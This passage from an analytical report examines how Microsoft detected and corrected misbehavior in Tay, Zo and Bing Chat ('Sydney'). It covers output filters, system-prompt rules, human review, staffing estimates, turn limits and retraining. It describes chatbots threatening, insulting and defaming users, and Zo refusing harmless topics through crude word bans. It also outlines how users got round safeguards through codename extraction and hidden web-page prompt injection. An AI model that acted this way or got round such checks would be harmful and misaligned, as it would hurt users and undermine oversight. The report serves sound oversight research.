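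The filter was also inconsistent. After the first list disappeared, Roose asked again, stressing that the scenario was hypothetical and that Bing would not be breaking any rules. Bing wrote another list, which again included hacking and spreading propaganda, and this one stayed. Bing had copied Roose's disclaimers into its answer, which may have made a classifier less likely to flag it. Other explanations are possible. For example, the lists may have differed in detail, but Roose's transcript only summarizes the one that vanished.

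The messages about love all stayed up too. They didn't mention viruses or nuclear codes. A filter that checks one message at a time could easily miss the pressure that built up as the chatbot kept telling a married man that he did not love his wife.

Roose asked the chatbot what had triggered the deletion. It confidently described a "safety override," which it said blocked content that was harmful "physically, emotionally, financially" or that manipulated the user. The phrase about physical, emotional and financial harm also appears in the leaked system prompt, in a rule about users' requests. The model probably adapted that rule to answer his question, so its description is weak evidence of what the filter covered.

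The filter had faults, but it was already correcting Bing Chat on February 14 by deleting replies, three days before Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

### The rules in the system prompt

The system prompt was supposed to prevent bad replies. In the text that von Hagen obtained, Microsoft told the chatbot to be positive and engaging, avoid controversy, never reveal the name Sydney, and decline requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people. If a user asked for harmful content, the chatbot could do a similar but harmless task instead.

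Most of the safety rules were about what users might ask for, and covered harmful requests, copyrighted text and attempts to manipulate the chatbot. None dealt directly with the chatbot starting an argument or insulting the user. The Reddit user had asked for cinema listings, so a rule about harmful requests did not apply. The instruction to be positive did apply, but Bing seems to have followed it partly by ending its complaints with a smiling emoji.

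Even a direct rule might have failed. Bing Chat had a very clear rule against revealing its codename, and several users got around it within days.

### Employees who read users' messages

The evidence for human review comes from a statement Microsoft gave to The Telegraph. According to Computing's *Microsoft staff can read Bing chatbot messages*, a spokesman said the company used "both automated and manual reviews of prompts shared with Bing" to monitor and respond to inappropriate behavior. Microsoft removed identifying details from the data, and only employees with a business need could see it.

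Microsoft did not say when this review began, so it is unclear whether people were reviewing prompts during the ten days in question. The spokesman called it common practice in search, which suggests that employees could have been reading prompts from the day of the launch, or even during the earlier tests. But Microsoft had added notes to its privacy statement only the week before, saying that chatbot data was subject to human processing. The new wording may have described an old practice more clearly or accompanied a new one.

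It is also unclear how much the reviewers saw. A prompt is what the user writes, and "inappropriate behavior" could equally mean a user asking for bomb-making instructions or a chatbot comparing a reporter to Hitler. Computing says the employees could read conversations, which would include the chatbot's replies. Someone who read only the user's side of the argument about the date would have seen a fairly patient person trying to see a film, and would have missed what the chatbot said.

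Nothing in the statement suggests that the reviewers could stop a reply. According to O'Brien, Bing answered complicated questions in a few seconds, which left no time for an employee to read and approve the answer. On this evidence, the manual review took place after Bing had sent its replies.

There are some signs that Microsoft staff were closely following how people used the product. *The new Bing & Edge*, a company post from the evening of February 15, reported that 71 percent of ratings on the AI-powered answers were positive and mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions." Staff therefore knew within about a week that some sessions were extremely long, but this is different from monitoring individual conversations live. Roose's conversation ran for two hours and set off the filter three times, and the transcript shows no sign of a person stepping in.

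### Microsoft's explanation

The February 15 post also explained the strange replies. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that did not match its "designed tone." It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it. The company added that this "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it."

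Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Roose a similar explanation that day. He said the length and range of the conversation might have contributed to the odd replies, though he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. He also called such things "impossible to discover in the lab."

If the length of conversations was the main cause of Sydney's hostile replies, those replies should be rare early in a conversation. If the chatbot was reflecting its users' hostility, hostile users should have received most of the abuse. The published conversations allow only a rough test of these explanations.

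| Conversation | When the hostility or pressure began | What the user had been doing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen, as quoted by Willison | Probably the first reply | Asking whether its rules mattered more than not harming him |
| The quarrel about the date | After the eighth message or later | Insisting that the year was 2023 |
| O'Brien | Defensive after a handful of questions, with worse insults later | Asking about its mistakes |
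| Roose, the accusation of manipulation | After his 27th message | Urging it to continue when it wanted to stop |
| Roose, the declaration of love | After his 44th message | Agreeing to hear a secret |

The reply to von Hagen was most likely the chatbot's first in that conversation, judging by its opening words. It starts with "Hello, this is Bing," as does the first message Roose received, and the leaked rules limited the introduction "This is Bing" to the beginning of a conversation. The chatbot broke other rules, so it may have broken this one too. The number for the quarrel about the date is a minimum, because Willison quotes only highlights.

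Roose's conversation fits Microsoft's explanation well. The chatbot was mostly polite for the first 15 messages, and its later replies became extremely repetitive. Von Hagen's conversation and O'Brien's early questions don't fit the part about length. Willison describes another exchange that was not hostile but quickly became strange. A Reddit user asked whether Bing could remember their last conversation and pointed out that Bing had failed to retrieve it. By the fourth message in the screenshots, the chatbot was writing that it felt sad and scared.

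The idea that Bing reflected its users' tone has mixed support. Roose asked for dark and unfiltered answers and got them, and the chatbot's affection followed some friendly messages from him. But when he grew uncomfortable and tried to change the subject, the chatbot did not become more reserved. In the quarrel about the date, the user wrote that they had always had good intentions, and Bing accused them of having only bad ones. The user had been stubborn, but much less unpleasant than Bing.

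Microsoft did not claim that every bad reply came from a long session. Long conversations could still have been much riskier than short ones, even if a few short ones went wrong. Its reassurance that users would need a lot of prompting to see such replies is harder to defend, because O'Brien made the chatbot defensive with only a few questions and von Hagen probably needed only one message.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to the explanation for a different reason. He told O'Brien that it was "disingenuous" to present the failures as a matter of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users should harm others. The murder accusation supports his point, because it would have been false even in a friendly tone.

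Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful of examples" from a group of testers that had grown to a million (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023). He may be right that most people never saw one. But the famous examples came from people, many of them journalists or experienced users, who noticed something odd and published it. Mehdi's count may well leave out people who were insulted and just closed the window.

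## How long did correction take, and could people have checked every message first?

Microsoft stopped Tay within 16 hours of its launch and limited Bing Chat after ten days. A staff of a few dozen to a few hundred people could have read Tay's tweets before they appeared. To do the same for ChatGPT, OpenAI would need hundreds of thousands of people working at any moment.

### Correction times

Correction time runs from the first known bad output to the first change that stops or limits such outputs. That change is easy to date for both chatbots, but the first known bad output is harder to date.

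No report gives the exact time of Tay's first abusive tweet. eWeek wrote that Tay turned from bubbly to offensive within hours, and Digital Journal complained that Microsoft had let it post hate messages for hours during the day. Correction therefore probably took several hours, and it must have taken less than 16.

| Chatbot | Counting from | Counting to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | First abusive tweet, March 23, 2016, hour unknown | Last tweet, just past midnight | Probably several hours, less than 16 |
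| Bing Chat | Launch, February 7, 2023 | Five-turn limit, February 17 | 10 days |
| Bing Chat | Quarrel about the date, February 12 | Five-turn limit, February 17 | 5 days |
| Sydney, the earlier test version | Forum complaint, November 23, 2022 | Five-turn limit, February 17 | 86 days |

If we treat Bing Chat's February product as new, five days fits the definition better than ten, because the ten days include several before the earliest of the well-known hostile conversations. If we treat it as the same chatbot that Microsoft had been testing in India, correction took at least 86 days. The longer figure is plausible because the two had the same name and insulted people in the same way. But they may have run on different models, and nobody has confirmed that the replies in the forum complaint were authentic. The 86 days are best read as the time Microsoft had a written warning available,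 since far fewer people could use the chatbot for most of that period.

Both correction times could be shorter if Microsoft made partial corrections earlier. It may have added Tay's scripted replies about Gamergate during the day, and Bing Chat's filter was deleting some replies by February 14. But there is no public evidence that Microsoft introduced either the scripted replies or the filter in response to bad messages.

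The public evidence suggests that users noticed the problem first in both cases. eWeek credited Twitter users and the press with spotting the change in Tay. Microsoft's statement about the first 24 hours is too vague to show that its staff noticed earlier. With Sydney, a user complained on Microsoft's forum in November, and other users and journalists published the hostile replies in February. Employees may have seen some of these problems privately, but Microsoft has not said so.

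Microsoft discussed Bing Chat's strange replies in public on February 15 and limited conversations two days later, so at least two of the five days of delay passed after the company knew about the problem. The previous November, a Microsoft representative had answered the forum complaint, apparently without understanding it. Having more people read messages would not have helped much unless those readers could reach someone with the power to change the product.

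### The staffing sum for Tay

Human gatekeeping would have avoided the delay, at least for messages that the gatekeeper recognized as bad. The number of people it requires depends on how many messages there are and how long each one takes to read:

Reviewers needed at any moment = messages per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

The staffing figures in this section are calculated from published message counts and assumed review times of 10 and 30 seconds. The calculation divides by 3,600 because one reviewer can work that many seconds in an hour. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published staffing figures like these.

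Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 6,000 an hour. If checking each tweet took 10 seconds, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people to keep up. At 30 seconds each, it would have needed 50.

Ten seconds is plausible for spotting a slur in a tweet, since tweets were limited to 140 characters in 2016. A reviewer who also looked at the user's question or photo would need longer. The fastest pace that Sama's workers described for labeling toxic text works out to one passage every 130 seconds. At that pace, Tay would have needed 217 reviewers. That number is probably too high, since approving a joke is usually easier than labeling a description of abuse.

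The calculation also assumes that tweets arrive at a steady rate. Seventeen people can review 6,120 tweets an hour, only 120 more than the average number arriving. If traffic doubled for one hour, they would end it with 5,880 unread tweets and need another 49 hours to catch up. A staff of 25 would end the same hour with 3,000 unread tweets and clear them in one more hour.

Tay could post in bursts. When Microsoft accidentally put it back online on March 30, Tay repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times per second (Fortune, 2016). At five tweets a second, even 10-second reviews would take 50 people. But Tay seemed to be caught in a loop, replying to itself and a few other accounts. A human reviewer would probably have broken the loop by holding back the first few posts, because Tay could not have replied to tweets that never appeared.

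Reviewers would also have to work in shifts. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Seventeen seats would need about 71 employees, and 50 seats would need 210.

These numbers cover only Twitter. Tay also talked to people on Kik and GroupMe, and Microsoft has not published how many messages Tay sent there. If Tay sent as many there as on Twitter, checking every message would take twice as many staff.

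Finally, users would have had to wait for the review and for any queue ahead of it. In *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, Ingram (2016) quotes Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst who wanted Tay to refuse certain topics, as saying that Microsoft could have "simply manually moderated Tay for the first few days," even if that meant slower responses. Azhar said this within a day or so of the launch.

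### The same sum for Bing Chat and ChatGPT

About a month after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft reported more than 45 million chats, with roughly three per session. It did not define a chat, but ITPro's *Bing exceeds 100m daily users in AI-driven surge* describes chats as users prompting the model with questions. That description and the figure of three per session both suggest that a chat was one message and its reply. If so, Bing Chat sent about 1.5 million replies a day, or 62,500 an hour. If a chat was a whole conversation, it sent more.

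At this average rate, Bing Chat would have sent 7.5 million replies in the five days between the quarrel about the date and the five-turn limit. The real number was probably lower, because Microsoft was still gradually giving people access, but it was almost certainly far more than Tay's 96,000 tweets.

Use then grew quickly. By early May, Microsoft (2023) had counted over half a billion chats in 90 days. Subtracting the first month leaves about 455 million for the next two, or roughly 316,000 an hour. Checking every chat would have required about five times as many reviewers as in the first month.

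ChatGPT is much larger. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion the previous December, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts this at about 29,000 a second. By August the number had passed 3 billion a day, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*.

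| Chatbot and period | Replies per hour | People needed at any moment, 10 seconds each | People needed at any moment, 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | 6,000 | 17 | 50 |
| Bing Chat, first month | 62,500 | 174 | 521 |
| Bing Chat, next two months | 316,000 | 878 | 2,633 |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | 104 million | 289,000 | 868,000 |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 125 million | 347,000 | 1.04 million |

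ChatGPT probably handles even more messages now. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that over 1.2 billion people use it each week, compared with about 700 million in August 2025. If the average user still sends as many messages as then, the total is about 5.1 billion a day, and reading each reply for 10 seconds would occupy 595,000 people. This is a rough guess. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, but newer users may use the chatbot less than early users did.

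Ten seconds is also optimistic for a chatbot that writes several paragraphs at a time, especially if the reviewer has to read the earlier conversation. Reviewers can check replies only in languages they read. Two weeks after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* said the company had admitted more than a million people in 169 countries, and described Bing as fluent in over 100 languages. Microsoft would have needed a separate group of reviewers for each language, and some groups would have sat idle while others fell behind.

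### What reading a sample can do

A company that cannot read every message can read a random sample after they are sent. If reviewers read 1 percent of messages, they have a 99 percent chance of missing each bad one, so the chance that they see at least one of *k* bad messages is 1 − 0.99^*k*. This chance reaches 50 percent at about 69 bad messages, 63 percent at 100 and 95 percent at about 300. On average, the first bad message they read would be the hundredth bad message the chatbot had sent.

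One person could have checked one percent of Tay's tweets. That was 60 tweets an hour, which would have taken half an hour to read at 30 seconds each. We don't know what share of the tweets was offensive, but if it was one in a hundred, this person would have had an even chance of seeing an offensive tweet within about 70 minutes. Microsoft could then have shut Tay down much sooner, but dozens of offensive tweets would already have been public.

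About five people at a time could have read 1 percent of Bing Chat's replies in its first month. Their chance of finding Sydney depended on how common it was. If five conversations went wrong, which would fit Yusuf Mehdi's claim of a handful, reviewers reading a random 1 percent of conversations had about a 5 percent chance of opening one of them. If 200 went wrong, the chance was 87 percent. Because random reading is likely to miss rare failures, staff would have done better to start with the longest conversations or those in which the filter had deleted something.

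With 3 billion ChatGPT messages a day, checking even 1 percent at 30 seconds each would keep about 10,400 people busy at any given time. If OpenAI had people read one reply in 10,000 instead, it would need about 104. But if a fault affected one reply in a million, or 3,000 a day, those reviewers would have only a 26 percent chance of seeing an example on the first day, and thousands of users would probably receive one before a reviewer saw it.

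These calculations assume that reviewers read the sample promptly and recognize bad messages. The second assumption is doubtful for Bing Chat if reviewers, like its filter, see only one reply at a time.

### Where gatekeeping was a choice

Microsoft could have had people check Tay's tweets before they were posted. Fifty reviewers at a time is a lot for an experiment, but Facebook had already staffed M on a similar scale for far fewer users. Tay's posts were jokes and small talk, so a one-minute delay would have mattered little to users, and the tweets under review were going to be public anyway. Microsoft could also have needed fewer reviewers by making Tay post less. Ten people spending 30 seconds on each tweet could have approved 1,200 an hour, a fifth of what Tay actually posted.

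Microsoft could probably have hired enough people to check every Bing Chat message during the first month. At 30 seconds per review, this would have required 521 reviewers working at any one time and about 2,200 employees in all. But people expect a search engine to answer in seconds, and many would not have wanted a stranger to read their questions first. Checking every message would have made the public product far less useful, even if Microsoft had been willing to pay for it.

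But Microsoft had a waitlist, so it could have admitted users more slowly than a million in two weeks. Fifty reviewers on duty at all times could have approved 144,000 replies a day, roughly a tenth of the first month's daily average. In a preview of that size, with users who had agreed to slow answers and to having their chats read, employees would have had a good chance of seeing Sydney's insults before the wider public did.

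OpenAI cannot have people approve every ChatGPT reply before it is sent. Even if each check took only 10 seconds, 3 billion messages a day would require almost 1.5 million full-time reviewers, and every user would still have to wait for one of them. People certainly helped to train ChatGPT, and they may read some of its conversations.

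## Which fixes did Microsoft actually apply?

Microsoft shut Tay down and later released a replacement that refused to discuss some subjects at all. It kept Bing Chat running, but shortened its conversations and made it end some early. Nothing suggests that employees began approving either chatbot's messages before users saw them. Microsoft may have retrained the model behind Bing Chat, but its April 2023 account of the product's safeguards does not mention retraining.

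### Tay's shutdown and accidental return

Microsoft deleted some of Tay's tweets, and it may also have blocked a few users and scripted Tay's replies about Gamergate. Deleting a tweet did not change the software that had produced it. The abusive tweets stopped only when Microsoft took Tay offline on March 24, 2016, which also ended its harmless jokes.

Microsoft presented the shutdown as temporary. In its March 25 apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that the company would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious users.

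Tay returned five days later by accident. According to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, Microsoft was still fixing the previous week's problems when it switched on the Twitter account during a test. Tay posted that it was smoking cannabis in front of the police, and The Independent's *TayTweets* also mentions a few foul-mouthed tweets. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that Tay then posted "You are too fast" over and over, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft then made the account private.

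Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the sentence was an automatic reply to people who wrote to Tay too often. If so, when Tay sent the reply to its own account, it counted as another message and set off another reply. The loop would then have come from a safeguard that limited heavy users without exempting Tay itself.

We can't tell from this return whether Microsoft had fixed the racist replies, because Tay was online only briefly and spent much of that time repeating one sentence. It does show that a week after the account had caused a scandal, a test version could post to more than 200,000 followers without anyone approving its messages. Testing on a separate account with no followers would have kept the mistake private.

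Microsoft never relaunched Tay. Nine months after the shutdown, it released a different chatbot called Zo.

### Zo and its forbidden subjects

Zo appeared on the messaging app Kik in December 2016. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that it would not discuss Brexit, Black Lives Matter or whether Hillary Clinton was a crook. After four refusals, the reporter asked Zo what it wanted to talk about, and it suggested who invented the first pickle.

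The reporter also sent Zo a video clip of Hitler, and Zo replied that it couldn't read that type of file yet. Some of Tay's worst posts had been captions on users' photos, and a chatbot can't write an offensive caption for a picture it can't open. Releasing Zo on Kik also helped, because a bad reply there went to the person chatting, whereas Tay's tweets were public. Zo later joined Twitter too.

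Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's technology was more evolved than Tay's, but the two had the same technical foundation. The difference users noticed most was that Zo avoided a list of subjects.

*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes the usual way of blocking a subject, which is a word list of banned strings, or sequences of letters. The software can send a prepared warning when a user's message contains a banned string, and it can discard a chatbot's draft that contains one.

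A word filter's results depend heavily on how it handles a banned string inside a longer word. Darius Kazemi, the bot maker who wanted Tay to label the sources of its phrases, published a free filter that rejects any tweet containing a banned string anywhere. This catches variants of a slur that the developer did not think to list. It also rejects "homogenous" and "Pakistan," whose first four letters are a slur. Kazemi said he was willing to lose a few such words to avoid missing real abuse. Schlesinger and colleagues object that the filter makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible.

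Kazemi's choice makes sense for a bot that tweets wordplay, since it can easily write another joke, but it is much worse for Zo, which Microsoft presented as a teenager's friend. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes more than a year of testing Zo. When the writer said "I get bullied sometimes," Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim," Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion.

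Zo also dismissed the writer's remark that a song had played at their bar mitzvah, but it responded normally to a message about going to church on Sunday. The two messages about bullying are almost a controlled experiment, because they differed only in the words that set off the refusal. Whatever method Microsoft used, those words outweighed everything else in the message.

Zo also made the opposite mistake, raising a forbidden subject itself. In 2017, a BuzzFeed News reporter asked what it thought about healthcare. According to Neowin, Zo replied in its fourth message of the conversation that most people practiced "it" peacefully, but that "the quaran is very violent."

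The question contained nothing for a filter on users' messages to catch. A filter on Zo's own messages should have caught a remark about the Quran, but it might have missed this one because the misspelling "quaran" does not contain the string "Quran." Or Microsoft may have been checking only what users wrote.

The reply reads like a fragment of someone's argument about Islam. Microsoft had built Zo's personality from public conversations and some private chats, so Zo may have been reusing a sentence from that material. If so, blocking the topic had not removed the sentence and had only stopped the most obvious prompts from producing it. The reporter also sent a message containing only Osama bin Laden's name, and Zo responded with an opinion about his capture, although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid politics.

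Some offensive replies contain no word that a developer would want to ban. Schlesinger and colleagues were talking to Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group that uses First Nations music. When they asked a follow-up question with a typo in it, Zo answered "Choctaw," the name of a Native American people. The reply treated one Indigenous people as interchangeable with another. The researchers recommend training chatbots on many kinds of respectful conversation about race, which would change what a chatbot tends to say instead of removing words afterward.

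People at Microsoft changed Zo's behavior in two cases after outsiders complained. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had acted to eliminate replies like the one about the Quran. Shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Zo's responses to some words became less hostile, and it began trying to change the subject before leaving a conversation about Jews or Arabs. Microsoft also said the Zo team reviewed users' concerns, which is review after the fact.

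A Microsoft spokesperson gave Quartz a longer list of methods for reducing bias in Zo, including machine learning, rules and "real-time human injection." Microsoft did not explain the last phrase, which might mean that employees could step into conversations or add new answers while Zo was running. The spokesperson also mentioned more than 100 million conversations, so employees could not have followed all of them.

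The chatbot platform Pandorabots had a human supervisor check only what its bots might learn from users, which takes much less work than checking every message the bots send. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that the bots could remember details within one conversation, but that the supervisor had to approve anything a user taught them before they used it with others. She said organized trolls had tried several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Microsoft could have used such a check on Tay if strangers' messages were changing its replies to everyone. The check would not have stopped the repeat command, because a bot can echo a sentence without learning it.

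Microsoft closed Zo in stages during 2019.

### Why Bing Chat's conversations became shorter

Microsoft's first announced fix for Sydney was a limit on the length of conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice dated February 17, 2023, Microsoft said it was capping chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation so that the model would not "get confused."

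This works because the system prompt makes up a smaller share of what the model receives as the conversation grows. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the April account of the product's safeguards, explains that the software sends the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results together. The system prompt stays about the same length, but each turn adds to the conversation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system prompt has 1,000 words and each turn adds 200. The conversation would be as long as the system prompt after five turns and ten times as long after 50. Microsoft sends only recent history, so the growth stops at some point, but by then most of the text may be conversation.

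The chatbot's own replies are part of that text. If it has just written something hurt or angry, the most natural continuation is often another reply in that tone. Clearing the conversation removes those replies, so the next session starts with only the instructions, the new message and any search results.

According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, long sessions also sometimes left the model unable to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions. A model that attributes its own insult to the user might respond as though the user had started a fight. Microsoft later added background tags to help the model track who had said what.

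The chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose after his 44th message, so a five-turn limit would have ended their conversation long before then. The limit would not have prevented the threat to Marvin von Hagen if, as seems likely, that was the chatbot's first reply.

Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If that count included the chatbot's replies, 50 messages would be 25 turns. At that rate, every million conversations would include about 10,000 of this length. Two days before the cap, the company had written of "a few 2 hour chat sessions," which makes the problem seem much smaller.

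Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported that the cap had made the chatbot ineffective for tasks such as coding and formatting text, which often take several rounds of corrections.

Microsoft began to raise the limit after only four days, but the first increase was a single turn, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that ordinary searches also counted toward the daily chat total until a further change, which Microsoft promised that day. Later increases appear in Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

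| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Tom's Hardware |
| February 24 | No increase reported | 100 | Digital Trends |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| Between March 8 and March 25 | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 | Pureinfotech |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

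The table leaves out one temporary reversal. In early March, Mikhail Parakhin said the session limit had dropped from eight turns back to six, which he called a regression.

Microsoft attributed the increases in the turn limit to improvements in the product. When the limit reached ten turns, Yusuf Mehdi tweeted that engineers were making "steady progress with quality of experience." Microsoft tested the 20-turn limit over a weekend before keeping it, and Michael Schechter, a vice president, said everything looked to be working well. Neither published the number of hostile replies before and after the increases.

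By June, the limit was 30 turns, enough to reach the point in Roose's conversation where the chatbot accused him of manipulation, which came after his 27th message. If short sessions alone had been preventing hostile replies, those replies should have returned as the sessions got longer. Microsoft kept raising the limit, which suggests that it did not see them return, or at least not often enough to lower the limit again. Its other changes may have helped, but Microsoft made several at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects from the cap's.

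### Closed subjects and new tones

By February 21, Bing Chat was also ending conversations about itself. When a user asked "Who is Sydney?", it said that it would prefer not to continue the conversation and that it was still learning. Tom's Hardware got the same response to "What is Bing Chat?" and even "How are you?"

Ending the chat when a user asks about Bing's feelings has the same weakness as Zo's topic blocking. Such questions may have led to some of Bing's strangest replies, but many people also begin a polite conversation with "How are you?" Bing had previously argued with users, and now it ended conversations before they had said anything controversial.

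Microsoft did not announce how it had done this. An employee could have added a line to the system prompt telling the model to end such conversations, probably with the exact sentence to use. Or a classifier could have detected the subject in the user's message and sent the sentence without involving the model. A change to the system prompt is likely, because it is quick and Microsoft was already using the prompt to steer the chatbot. But Microsoft did not publish the edits it made in February, so nobody outside the company can check which lines it changed or when.

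About a week after the six-turn limit, Microsoft announced that it had also "improved some chat behaviors" that made Bing's responses seem "defensive or adversarial," or that limited them unnecessarily. This comes closer than the cap to fixing what went wrong in the argument about the date, because it addresses the chatbot's behavior rather than the length of conversations. Microsoft didn't explain how it made the changes or give examples. It may have rewritten the system prompt, adjusted the filters, retrained the model or done all three.

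Microsoft also added three tone settings, saying it wanted to let people choose the behavior that suited them. "Precise" gave shorter answers focused on search, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" was in between. The settings may have reduced surprises, because someone who picks "Creative" expects a chattier reply, but they didn't filter output, and Microsoft didn't claim they did. A counter with colored lights now showed how many turns remained.

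### What came back

Even after these fixes, people brought the Sydney persona back in the spring of 2023 by hiding instructions in the text of web pages. When the chatbot read such a page, the model received the hidden text with the rest of the page and could treat it as instructions, even though the user had not typed it. This is another form of the prompt injection that Kevin Liu used in February.

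A limit on turns offers little protection here, because the hidden text can affect the first reply of a new session. The update that made Bing less defensive may also have made the problem slightly worse, because it fixed a fault that had sometimes kept the chatbot from recognizing the page open in Edge, Microsoft's browser. Reading pages more reliably makes the chatbot more useful for summarizing them, but it also gives the people who write those pages more influence over its answers.

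Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in November 2023. The following February, users published replies in which Copilot threatened people and demanded that they worship it. Many had given it a prompt that already described it as a powerful AI with a new name and said that people had to worship it. Microsoft said that users had written such prompts to bypass its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters to detect and block them.

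The explanation is reasonable for those prompts, since they asked for the character that Copilot then played. Those exchanges are weaker evidence of hostility than the argument over a film listing. But Microsoft had known for a year that users would try to bring out a hidden personality, and it still had to update its filters after users found a new way to ask for one.

In August 2024, Microsoft removed the chatbot's older mode. This ended access to the mode, but does not show whether anyone had fixed the model or the instructions behind it.

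### Filters and the question of retraining

Microsoft's April 2023 document is the fullest account of how it tried to control Bing Chat. It describes classifiers that flag harmful text in searches, users' messages and the chatbot's replies. When they flag something, the software can withhold the reply, change the topic or send the user to ordinary search results. The replies that vanished from Roose's screen fit this description fairly well.

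Microsoft wrote that it had designed "additional" classifiers and filters for the new chat features. It meant in addition to the safeguards it already used for ordinary search, so the word does not show that these were a response to Sydney. Some were probably running at launch, since a filter was deleting replies by February 14. Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, said the company had added new safeguards after learning from early users (Microsoft), but she did not specify which ones.

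Microsoft's operations teams also reviewed the problems that users reported, and red teams, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, kept testing the chatbot after its release. Neither group approved replies before users saw them.

Microsoft also built a way to test the chatbot on a large scale:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies.
2. A program played the user and held those conversations with Bing.
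3. GPT-4 labeled the results, using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those for human experts.
4. Staff refined the guidelines until the model's labels largely agreed with people's.
5. Microsoft used the labels to measure how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Tests like these can show whether a new filter or instruction helps before millions of people use it. But they depend on the templates. If no expert had thought of a user who calmly insists on the correct year, the simulated users would probably not have had that argument. Microsoft did not say whether it had recreated Sydney's known conversations this way.

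Retraining would mean changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Microsoft comes closest to mentioning this in the April document, where it writes that the red-team testers' findings "are used to expand the datasets that Bing uses for improving the system." Such a dataset could contain examples for retraining the language model, but it could also train a classifier or serve as test questions, and neither of those would change the language model.

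The document is clearer about the period before launch. Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 without added safeguards from late summer 2022, and what they learned contributed to "advances in model development." This is evidence that the testing had some influence on the model before Bing Chat opened to the public, but not that Microsoft repaired the model after Sydney's replies became known.

Microsoft's later documents still emphasize the software around the model. The February 2024 version (Microsoft, 2024) describes the classifiers, system prompt and turn limits in almost the same words as the year before. A later note on Copilot still lists classifiers that check both users' messages and the system's output (Microsoft). *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* calls Microsoft's filtering technology "essential" to releasing chat in Bing, but the article promotes a filtering product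 that Microsoft sells, so we should expect it to stress the filters.

Microsoft's company-wide reports cover broader practices. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists advice on writing system prompts among the guidance the company published for developers in 2023. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* highlights new safety tools for images, audio, video and software that can act with some independence. Neither point shows what happened to the model behind Sydney.

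It is still quite possible that Microsoft retrained the model. Companies often update models without describing each change, and "improved some chat behaviors" would be an ordinary way to announce such an update. Microsoft could test this by giving the February and June versions the same conversations and system prompt, with the filters off. If the June version was consistently less hostile, the model itself had probably changed. Outsiders could not run this comparison through the public product, because they saw only the combined effect of the model, its instructions and the filters.

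The table below lists the fixes for both chatbots, including some whose timing or method is uncertain. A "no" in the last column means that Microsoft did not mention retraining when it described the fix, though it may still have retrained the model.

| Date | Fix | Where it acts | Who or what decides | Retraining documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Deleting Tay's tweets | Output, after posting | Probably people | No |
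| March 2016 | Blocking some of Tay's users | Access | Unclear | No |
| March 23, 2016, or earlier | Scripted replies about Gamergate | Probably input and output | Software, using text that people wrote | No |
| March 24, 2016 | Shutting Tay down | Access | People | No |
| March 30, 2016 | Making Tay's account private after its accidental return | Access | People | No |
| December 2016 | Blocking topics in Zo | Input, possibly output | Software, using rules that people wrote | No |
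| 2017 and 2018 | Changing Zo's replies after press inquiries | Unclear | People made the changes, software applied them | No |
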